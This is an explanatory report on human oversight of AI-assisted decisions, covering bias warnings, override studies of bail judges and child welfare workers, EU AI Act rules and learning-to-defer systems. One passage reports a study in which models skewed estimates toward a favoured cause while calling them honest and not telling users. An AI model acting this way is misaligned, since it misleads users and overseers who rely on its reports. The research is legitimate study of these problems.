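Suppose a bank uses an AI tool to predict which loan applicants will repay. The tool is right 90% of the time overall, but only 74% for recent immigrants, who make up a fifth of applicants, and 94% for everyone else. (The numbers are invented.) In 1,000 applications, it makes 52 errors among the 200 immigrants and 48 among the other 800. A loan officer who handles 20 applications a week would probably not notice the difference, because in an average week the tool misjudges about one of her four immigrant applicants and one of the other 16, which looks like two unrelated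 mistakes. She also never learns about some mistakes, because an applicant she turns down has no chance to repay.

The tool can be biased and confident at once. If it stated 90% confidence in every prediction, its overall calibration error would be zero, but that confidence would be 16 points too high for immigrants and 4 points too low for everyone else.

### Accuracy by group

Developers can use a model card, a document that accompanies a model, to report how well the model works for different groups of people. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A card also describes how the developers built the model and what they assumed. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the proposal has nine sections and asks for results for people who belong to more than one group, such as immigrant women.

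Results for small groups are imprecise. If the bank tested its tool on 200 immigrants, the 74% would have a margin of error of about 6 points. For a subgroup of 20 people, the margin would be about 19 points, so the card could show a large gap where none exists or fail to show a real one.

There is little evidence on whether the people who make decisions read model cards. Most users of the fictional chatbot Theta never opened the sources linked in its answers, and a separate technical document probably gets even fewer readers. The law sometimes requires disclosure. *BiasLab* (2026) notes that New York City bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a published independent bias audit. But publishing an audit doesn't put a warning in front of the recruiter assessing a candidate.

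Even a loan officer who had read the card would know only that the tool is less accurate for immigrants, not whether it rejects or approves too many of them.

### When nobody warns people

People tend to adopt a system's bias if nobody mentions it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI recommendations. Each time, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from another racial group. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so a sensible choice always included two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers based the "moderate" bias in the recommendations on how real language models had ranked résumés.

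| High-status jobs | AI favoured White candidates | People favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| Balanced recommendations | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People reproduced the AI's moderate bias almost exactly and corrected only a little for its severe bias. Each person saw only two sets of biased recommendations, so they had few chances to notice a pattern. But a low opinion of the AI did not fully protect them. When the AI was severely biased against White candidates, participants who called its recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs.

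Some biases may be easier to resist than others. Among people who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severe bias changed choices by 4 points on average when it matched common racial stereotypes, and by 49 points when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was more obvious. If so, a warning may be most useful for biases that people don't expect.

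In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues studied 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to test whether explanations can expose an AI's bias without a separate warning. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the clinicians judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw chest X-rays and an AI's assessment, and half also saw a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the AI.

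The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted bone density instead of the lungs. Another tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients, and its heatmap highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, or 4.4 points with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 points with heatmaps. Healthcare Dive reports that this 2.3-point improvement was not statistically significant. If the clinicians had recognised the bias and ignored the advice, their accuracy should have returned to roughly 73%. Most of the loss remained, so the heatmaps did not lead them to correct for the bias, let alone overcorrect. A heatmap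 over the bones helps only a clinician who works out that the model has inferred the patient's age from them.

### An instruction or a description

A developer can also change how the system phrases its advice. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and the researchers told them to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers assigned the man's race and religion at random, so the same emergency could involve a white man for one participant and a Black man for another.

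Some participants had no AI advice, while others got advice from a language model. In some cases, the researchers had trained the model to recommend calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a description ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model detected no risk of violence, the instruction version recommended medical help and the description version showed no flag.

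The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio of 1 means the man's race or religion made no difference. If people called the police on 20% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police on about 28% of African-American men.

| Odds of calling the police | No AI | Biased instruction | Biased description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American or white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
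| Clinicians: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American or white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios for biased instructions differ from 1 by more than chance could explain. People showed no clear bias without AI, although the summaries stated the man's race outright, which may have made them more careful. The instructions introduced a bias among both clinicians and non-experts. The descriptions did not introduce a bias or produce a clear overcorrection, though the margins of error are too wide to rule out a modest overcorrection.

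The descriptions worked largely because people ignored them. A biased flag had no detectable effect on whether people called the police. Non-experts did not clearly respond to the unbiased model's flags either, so for them the softer wording removed the advice's influence along with its bias. Clinicians did follow the unbiased flags to some extent, even though nobody had told them which model they had. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have flagged so many calls that clinicians found it unreasonable.

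*Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI advice, argues that even descriptive systems can favour particular goals and values. In the crisis-line example, the developer chose to flag the risk that the man would hurt someone, but could have flagged the risk that the police would hurt him.

### Telling people about the bias

Nobody warned these participants that the system was biased. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested such warnings on 350 people who predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers trained the AI on data in which women repaid less often than men. One version of the AI used the applicant's gender, and another used the applicant's university, a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

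Participants judged ten applicants, read a disclosure, and then judged ten more. The disclosure stated that the AI had predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women, and that this failed a common test for discrimination, which requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one. Some participants in the university version also saw a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. More than half of all participants saw each prediction explained by a bar chart of how much each fact had counted for or against the applicant.

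The explanations alone helped people notice the bias when the AI used gender, but not when it used university. In both versions, the explanations led people to approve fewer women. Many people seem to have treated the chart as a justification. Some repeated the AI's bias, saying that a women's college was not a "good" one.

The disclosure's effect depended on what else people could see:

| | Did people notice more bias? | Did their decisions become more equal? |
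|---|---|---|
| Bias disclosed, no explanations | No clear change | No clear change |
| Bias and college chart disclosed, no explanations | Yes | No clear change |
| Bias disclosed, explanations, AI used gender | No clear change, as many had already noticed | More women approved, but the gap did not clearly shrink |
| Bias disclosed, explanations, AI used university | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and college chart disclosed, explanations | Yes | Yes |

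People who knew about the bias but couldn't see its role in each prediction had little basis for deciding which predictions to correct. In each set of ten applicants, the AI had approved three of five men and two of five women. Approving one more woman would have made the rates equal, but the disclosure did not indicate which woman. With an explanation, people could see that a women's college had counted heavily against a particular applicant, and some reversed the AI's decision for that reason.

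However, people who had both explanations and disclosures made decisions no fairer than those of people who had neither. The disclosures mainly undid the harm the explanations had caused. Everyone read some disclosure between the two rounds, so part of the change could come from practice or from the fairness questions participants had just answered.

It is hard to tell whether anyone overcorrected. In the university version, people who were given explanations and both disclosures approved more applicants who would repay late, and their accuracy fell by about 1%. But because the researchers had built the data so that women repaid less often, almost any move towards equal approval would lower accuracy. Some people did not correct for the bias at all, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

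The full disclosure reduced people's trust in the AI when the AI used university and people also had explanations. When the AI used gender, disclosure had no clear effect on trust, perhaps because the bias was already visible.

### Warnings about chatbots

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a language model instructed to change their minds. Some first read a warning that such models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning roughly halved how much their attitudes changed. Their trust in generative AI fell by less than a point on a 100-point scale, a drop that could be due to chance.

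In one of the two experiments, some people also learned which side the model would argue for. This made no detectable difference, perhaps because the model's position became obvious once it began to argue. The loan officer can't spot bias this way, because one rejection doesn't reveal a pattern.

Every model in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the results don't show whether the warning would also make people dismiss balanced information. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) gives some reason for concern. Researchers told some people that a model favoured the political side they opposed, whether progressive or conservative, and this made the model less persuasive. The same model could hardly have favoured both sides, so a claim of bias can weaken a model's influence even when the claim is wrong.

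Vaguer labels have less effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a notice that the chatbot was an AI did not reduce the chatbot's influence. Support for a policy rose by 13.1 points among people who saw the notice and by 12.6 points among people who did not, although 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it.

A specific warning can also change people's opinion of a chatbot without much changing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners on 2,610 people who discussed a real personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. Banners that named this tendency made people rate the chatbot as less objective, but had only a limited effect on how far its advice swayed them. The banners also didn't change how understood and cared for people felt.

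The researchers wrote the warnings in all these experiments, but a model can't be relied on to supply its own. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and a bad cause if it fell on the other. The researchers set the threshold at the model's median estimate when donations weren't mentioned, so an unbiased model's estimates would favor the good cause about half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%.

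Gemini often acknowledged the bias in its written reasoning, while Claude models often described their estimates as honest. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million spots, then lowered that to 36 million, just below the 40 million threshold that would help the good cause. The answers shown to users mostly didn't mention the bias. Any single estimate could have been honest, so the researchers could detect the bias only by comparing many answers to versions of the question that differed in one detail.

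### A warning people can act on

A useful warning about bias identifies the cases it applies to, the likely direction of the error, and something the person can check. Suppose a bank uses a tool to assess 1,000 loan applications, and the tool misjudges one in ten. Of the 200 immigrant applicants, 100 would repay. The tool wrongly rejects 46 of those and wrongly approves 6 of the other 100, so it rejects 140 immigrants in total, about a third of them wrongly. The warning "This tool may be biased" would apply to all 1,000 applications. The bank could instead put a notice beside each of the 140 rejections, saying that the tool often underrates immigrants with short credit histories and asking the loan officer to look at payslips and rent records.

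The notice does not justify approving all 140, which would correct 46 errors but add 94. Her review helps only if she is right more often than the tool, which is 67% accurate on these files. If she can use the payslips to judge 85% of both good and bad applicants correctly, she corrects about 39 errors and adds about 14, and accuracy across all 1,000 applications rises from 90% to 92.5%.

The bank could also use Betley and colleagues' method and run each application twice, changing only the facts that reveal where the applicant comes from. If the AI's decision changed, the officer would have a reason to doubt that rejection. One participant in Goyal and colleagues' study made a rough version of this comparison by hand, and overruled a rejection after seeing the AI approve a man with the same occupation. The bank would have to change the proxies too, such as a short credit history, but some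 of those may be legitimate evidence about repayment.

A developer who knows a bias this precisely should usually try to remove it first. Goyal and colleagues point out that this isn't always possible, for instance when a company pays to use someone else's model and can't change it.

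## What happens when people can override a recommendation?

An override is a person's decision to replace or cancel a system's recommendation or action, as when a loan officer approves an applicant whom the bank's tool rejected. Being able to override a system may make people more willing to use it, and may separately make their decisions with it better or worse. For example, loan officers might like a tool much more once they can overrule it, even though their overrides make the bank's decisions less accurate.

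### Control and willingness to use a system

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can change its answers. Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student. The researchers told them that a statistical model predicted the same ranks with an average error of 17.5 percentiles. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. Some could alter the model's forecasts if they chose the model.

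| What people could change | Chose the model, laboratory (288 people) | Chose the model, online (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |
| Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Half of the forecasts, by any amount | 73% | – |

About as many people chose the algorithm's forecasts when they could adjust them by at most 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10, and people with the 2-percentile limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. The option to adjust also makes people more likely to choose human forecasts. In a further experiment, it raised the share of people who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose an algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

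A third experiment, with 818 people, tested what happens after people have used the model and seen their results. In the second round, people who adjusted the model's forecasts within a 10-percentile limit had an average error of 17.9 percentiles, about the same as the 18.2 for people who used the forecasts unchanged. People who adjusted them freely were off by 20.3, and people who ignored the model were off by 24.5. The limit did not make people less satisfied. People who had been able to adjust the forecasts in the first round were more likely to use them unchanged in the second (30%, compared with 12% of those who had not).

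These figures allow a rough estimate of when control is worth its cost. Suppose the option to adjust raises the share of people who use a model from a to b. Each new user's error falls by g, the gap between their own accuracy and the model's, but adjustments add c to every user's error. The option lowers the average error when

(b − a)g > bc.

Given the laboratory shares (32% and 76%) and the third experiment's errors (g = 24.5 − 18.2 = 6.3), adjustments could add up to 3.6 percentiles of error before they cancelled the benefit. Free adjustment added about 2 percentiles. The estimate is rough because people chose their own method, so the errors partly reflect differences between the people who chose each method.

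The benefit disappears when people have to use the system anyway. Then a equals b, and letting people override the system is worthwhile only if their changes improve the forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had little chance of improving them, because they had no information about the students that the model lacked. The researchers note that larger adjustments may help when people have important information that the algorithm doesn't.

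### Catching a faulty risk score

Call workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, usually have such information. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 a tool has also given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without one.

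After the launch, the county discovered a fault that had fed the tool wrong inputs, often zeros instead of a family's real history, so some workers had seen scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those the tool had underrated and about 30% of the others. If they had simply followed the tool, the two rates would have been similar. Social workers' visits supported these choices. More than half of the underrated cases that received a visit led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

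Workers corrected high scores less well. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it had labelled by mistake. They evidently recognised some of the mistakes, but still investigated most of the mislabelled cases. Some of these families may have needed an investigation for other reasons.

The "correct" score in this study is the one the tool should have displayed, which could itself be a poor guide to a child's safety. The results therefore show that experienced people can catch a malfunction, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the workers were right to overrule the tool when it worked as intended.

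### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied an algorithm without that fault. They examined 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large city on the US East Coast between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

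A judge may override an algorithm because she is more lenient or because she thinks it has misjudged someone. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again, a rate of 20%. The algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest scores. If 14 of those would have gone on to do the same, its rate is 17.5%, and the judge's discretion has added 2.5 points. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order would match its rate exactly. (The numbers are invented.)

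The algorithm's 80 include people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so each judge's defendants carried about the same risk. For all defendants below a given score, they compared each judge's release rate with the misconduct rate among those released. They then extended the trend across judges to the point where a judge would release everyone in that group. Many judges were already close to that point, which makes the extension more believable.

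On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides no better than random. Results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes, so judges don't seem to have lost accuracy on one measure by concentrating on another.

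The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. Both groups overrode its recommendations about equally often, and the defendants involved looked similar on paper. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to some that predict a lot. In a survey, they also rated race and other demographic factors as much more important than the better judges did. The better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and defendants' finances.

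Unrelated cases affected the weaker judges too. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for other defendants fell by about 12 percentage points over the next two work periods, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research. The better judges' rate hardly changed.

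The bail study compares judges with the algorithm alone. It doesn't show that judges with an algorithm do worse than judges without one.

### Overrides in medicine and hiring

Physicians also depart from treatment guidelines, with mixed results. Angelova and colleagues describe research by Abaluck and colleagues (2021) on guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of the physicians' departures, and many physicians' decisions were no better than random. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. Since physicians depart from guidelines even in their own care, some departures probably reflect expertise.

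Both studies concern written guidelines. Computer alerts, such as warnings that two drugs may interact, add another difficulty, because a high dismissal rate can mean that clinicians are careless or that the alerts are bad. Suppose a system raises 100 alerts, of which ten matter, and a physician dismisses 90. If she acted on all ten important alerts, every dismissal was correct, but even if she dismissed all ten, 89% of her dismissals were correct. Since a physician can miss every important alert and still have a high share of correct dismissals, a hospital has to check separately how many of the important alerts its clinicians acted on.

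Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that managers who more often overrode an algorithm's hiring recommendations ended up with worse employees.

### What an override needs

The call workers could hear the call and open the county's records, which still held the correct family history when the tool's inputs were wrong. The judges, by contrast, usually decided from a short report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant or the lawyers. The report included some facts that the algorithm ignored, but few judges used them well. To override a system well, people therefore need both information that it lacks and an understanding of how much that information matters.

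De-Arteaga and colleagues think it also helped that the call workers had time to examine the records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers wonder whether workers hired later would do as well. The tool did not explain its scores, and they suggest that an explanation might have revealed the fault or might have convinced workers that they didn't need to check the records themselves. The bail hearings, by contrast, generally lasted less than five minutes, although the bail study did not test whether more time would have improved the judges' decisions.

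People also need the authority to act on their doubts, and some protection from blame when they do. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, she is an obvious person to blame, but she can point to the algorithm's advice if she followed it. Albright, an economist, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in only some cases. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, and Albright suggests this was because they made mistakes less damaging for the judge.

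Public scrutiny can strengthen this incentive. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra caution kept more people in jail with little benefit to public safety. Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that accountability to others reduced automation bias. These findings may be compatible if people think harder when they must justify how they reached a decision, but act more cautiously when they expect blame for a single bad outcome.

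Feedback is hard to provide because a detained defendant, like a rejected loan applicant, has no chance to prove the decision wrong. A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice will learn of any new arrest. Because she sees only her mistakes of leniency, learning from experience would tend to make her harsher. The weaker judges' reaction to one violent case suggests what can go wrong when judges learn from memorable stories. Totals over many cases would be more informative, provided that they include an estimate of what the detained defendants would have done if released.

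### Defaults, reasons and logs

The way a system presents a prediction can influence a decision. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that judges made different bail decisions when they received a recommendation as well as a risk prediction, although the predictions had not changed. In Angelova and colleagues' data, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention. Such a recommendation acts as a default, the outcome that follows unless someone objects.

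Designers can make a default stronger by making it harder to override. In Allegheny County, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating a "mandatory" case, but not to investigate a low-scoring one. After the launch, workers investigated 71% of the cases that qualified for the mandatory label, up from 58%. The approval rule probably contributed, but so did the score, and the study can't separate their effects.

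The bail system had a similar rule for the officers who prepare the judges' reports. They needed a supervisor's approval to recommend an override, and they recommended one in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. The judges, who needed no approval, overrode the algorithm more than twice as often, and nearly half of their overrides were lenient. Judges and officers do different jobs, so the approval rule may not explain the difference. But a designer who adds such a rule should consider which kind of error it will make more common. Requiring approval for overrides in only one direction makes sense if errors in that direction are much worse.

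Requiring a written reason for each override is a milder hurdle that may discourage impulsive overrides. But it also makes agreeing easier than overriding, which could encourage people to accept bad advice. Neither the bail study nor the child welfare study tested required reasons, so their effect on decisions is still open to argument. The bail results suggest asking about specific facts, such as whether the defendant has a treatable addiction, because the better judges used facts of that kind. If the form had only an empty box, judges could just as easily enter an out-of-state address. To avoid penalising disagreement, an agency could also ask for reasons in a random sample of the cases where people follow the system.

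The case for keeping logs is stronger, because both studies depended on them. De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare the displayed scores with the correct ones only because the county had recorded what the workers saw. The fault was impossible to reproduce, so nobody could have reconstructed the displayed scores afterwards. A useful log therefore holds the inputs, the recommendation as displayed, the person's decision and what happened next. It has to include the cases where the person agreed, because a log of overrides alone would leave out the errors that people failed to catch.

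### Disclosure and override in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires disclosure and an option to override for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what a provider must put in the instructions for use, including the system's expected accuracy, circumstances that could reduce it, known risks and, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The instructions must also describe the arrangements for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. This information goes to the deployer, such as a bank, and may never reach the loan officer using the system.

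The duties concerning the loan officer herself appear on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers must supply the system in a form that lets the people who oversee it do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
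- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration and asylum. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

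The law covers information and authority fairly well. Its term "support" might include enough time, but these oversight rules don't mention protection from blame or feedback on results. Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires anyone to measure whether overrides improve decisions.

Awareness of automation bias also gives only modest protection, since flawed suggestions lowered the scores of even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers neglects other causes of the bias, in a system's design and the setting where people use it. A provider that warns about automation bias still can't control how many cases an employer gives each reviewer per hour.

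None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and lending from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed changes to the timetable in November 2025, and the EU published the final version on 24 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an article by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU's stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards.

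Systems on the market before those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

### The case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green thinks the evidence suggests that they can't. The policies then do harm because they give agencies a false sense of security about faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for errors, leaving the blame with reviewers who had little chance of catching them. Green also told the *Financial Times*, in remarks reproduced by the University of Michigan's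 Ford School (2025), that human overseers have many cases to review on tight schedules.

Green proposes requiring agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that their plan for human oversight works, and then to obtain public approval. Such evidence is not yet a standard requirement. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that US policymakers are fast adopting human review as their default safeguard for AI in government, but doubts that it preserves accountability.

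The Allegheny results are a good reason not to treat Green's objection as a case for removing people. If the county had automated its decisions, the faulty scores would have determined which families it investigated until someone found the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people who are free to override a system can limit the damage when it malfunctions. But the Allegheny workers had advantages that many overseers lack, so the results support Green's demand for evidence as much as they answer the objection.

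The bail results fit Green's view better, because most judges' overrides did harm. But a rule against all overrides would also have stopped the 10% of judges who improved on the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues therefore doubt that one oversight policy can suit everyone, and suggest learning from the best judges and restricting the worst. A limit like the one Dietvorst and colleagues tested could do this for numerical forecasts, but a decision to release or detain can't be adjusted by a small amount, such as 2 percentiles.

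A court would also have to know which judges to restrict. The researchers could estimate what share of the judges beat the algorithm, but an average of about 600 cases per judge was too few to reliably identify which ones did.

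## When should a system pass a decision to a person?

An override relies on the person to find the cases where the system is wrong, and most of the bail judges did this badly. With deferral, the system decides the cases it is likely to get right and passes the rest to a person. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists often did worse after seeing an uncertain prediction from the AI than they did alone, which is a reason to consider deferral. The difficulty is choosing which cases to pass on.

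### The rule

A system should defer a case when the person's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the cost of the person's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), a mathematical paper, similarly counts the cost of deferring as the expert's errors plus a fixed charge for consulting the expert. If h is the person's chance of being right, s is the system's, and c is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong decision, the system should defer when

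h − s > c.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 cases of three kinds. (The numbers are invented.)

| Cases | System right | Person right | Correct decisions gained per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 98% | 90% | −0.08 |
| 300 | 85% | 88% | 0.03 |
| 100 | 60% | 80% | 0.20 |

The system alone gets 903 cases right and the person alone gets 884. If the system defers the last 100 cases to the person, the total rises to 923, a gain of 20. If it also defers the 300 before those, the total rises to 932, a gain of only 9, or one for every 33 reviews. If a review costs $10 and a wrong decision costs $100, c is 0.1 and only the last 100 cases are worth deferring. If a wrong decision costs $1,000, c is 0.01 and the other 300 are worth deferring too. The system should keep the first 600 even if reviews are free, because the person would make 48 more errors on them than the system does.

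The person in this example is less accurate than the system overall but still improves the result, because they decide only the deferred cases, where they are more accurate than the system. That advantage can be small. In Zhang and colleagues' income experiment, the cases that were hard for the AI were usually hard for people too.

### Modelling the person as well as the system

The simplest method is a confidence threshold, where the system defers whenever its confidence is below, say, 70%. This works in this example, provided the system's confidence matches its accuracy, because the person's advantage grows as the system's confidence falls. But a threshold doesn't account for what the person is good at. Suppose the last 100 cases include 50 that the person gets right 95% of the time and 50 that the person gets right 65% of the time, while the system is right 60% of the time on both. A threshold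 can't separate the two kinds, so if the person has time for only 50 reviews, those reviews gain about 10 correct decisions. A rule that also predicted the person's accuracy would pick the first kind and gain 17 or 18.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) compared two approaches. In "rejection learning", a model hands over cases when it is uncertain. In "learning to defer", it also adapts to the strengths and weaknesses of whoever decides next. Models that learned to defer were more accurate at every share of cases handed over. The best of them also outperformed both the decision-maker alone and a model that never deferred.

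A developer can train such a model on past cases and the expert's decision on each. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a method that fits into ordinary training. The method adds "defer" to the model's possible answers. Training rewards the right answer, and also rewards "defer" whenever the expert was right about that case.

Suppose X-rays of a certain kind show a fracture 60% of the time, and the radiologist reads 80% of them correctly. Training pushes the model towards weighting "fracture", "no fracture" and "defer" in the ratio 60:40:80, so the model defers. If the radiologist were right about only 55% of them, "fracture" would have the largest weight, so the model would give that answer itself. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the method is "consistent", which means that with enough data and a flexible enough model, it leads to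 the best possible rule.

Ignoring a model's uncertainty can also mean passing more decisions to people than necessary. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added a measure of uncertainty to a model that had learned to defer. For diagnosing fluid around the lungs, this cut the share of patients the model passed to a doctor from 69% to 36%, with the same score on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

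Who looks first also matters. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared several ways for an AI and physicians to spot a severe lung condition on chest X-rays. Accuracy was 86.9% when the AI went first and deferred to a physician if unsure. It was 82.4% when the physician went first and passed doubtful cases to the AI, which was lower than the AI's 84.7% alone. The margins of error are about four points, so the ranking is uncertain. But it is plausible, because the physicians were less accurate alone (80.8%) than the AI, and when the less accurate of the two goes first, the other never gets to check its confident mistakes.

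### CoDoC

Hospitals often can't retrain the diagnostic AI they buy, because of regulation or because the manufacturer won't share the model. CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, therefore takes only confidence scores from the AI. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) fitted it to past cases with the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis, for instance from a biopsy. For each score, CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right, separately for patients with and without the disease, and it defers to the clinicians where they did better. The developer chooses how heavily to weigh missed cancers relative to false alarms.

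The UK data used to fit CoDoC had 12,169 cases but only 243 cancers, too few to show which thresholds are best. Suppose clinicians corrected the AI on two past images, with scores of 0.42 and 0.55, and the AI did no better than they did on any image between 0.3 and 0.7. Deferring everything from 0.41 to 0.56 would fit the record as well as deferring everything from 0.31 to 0.69, but the second rule could send many more future patients to a clinician. CoDoC averages over nearby scores to get a single set of boundaries, rather than simply using the thresholds that worked best on past cases.

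They then tested it on mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two radiologists normally read each one and a third may settle disagreements.

| | Cancers detected | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two radiologists, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to detect more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
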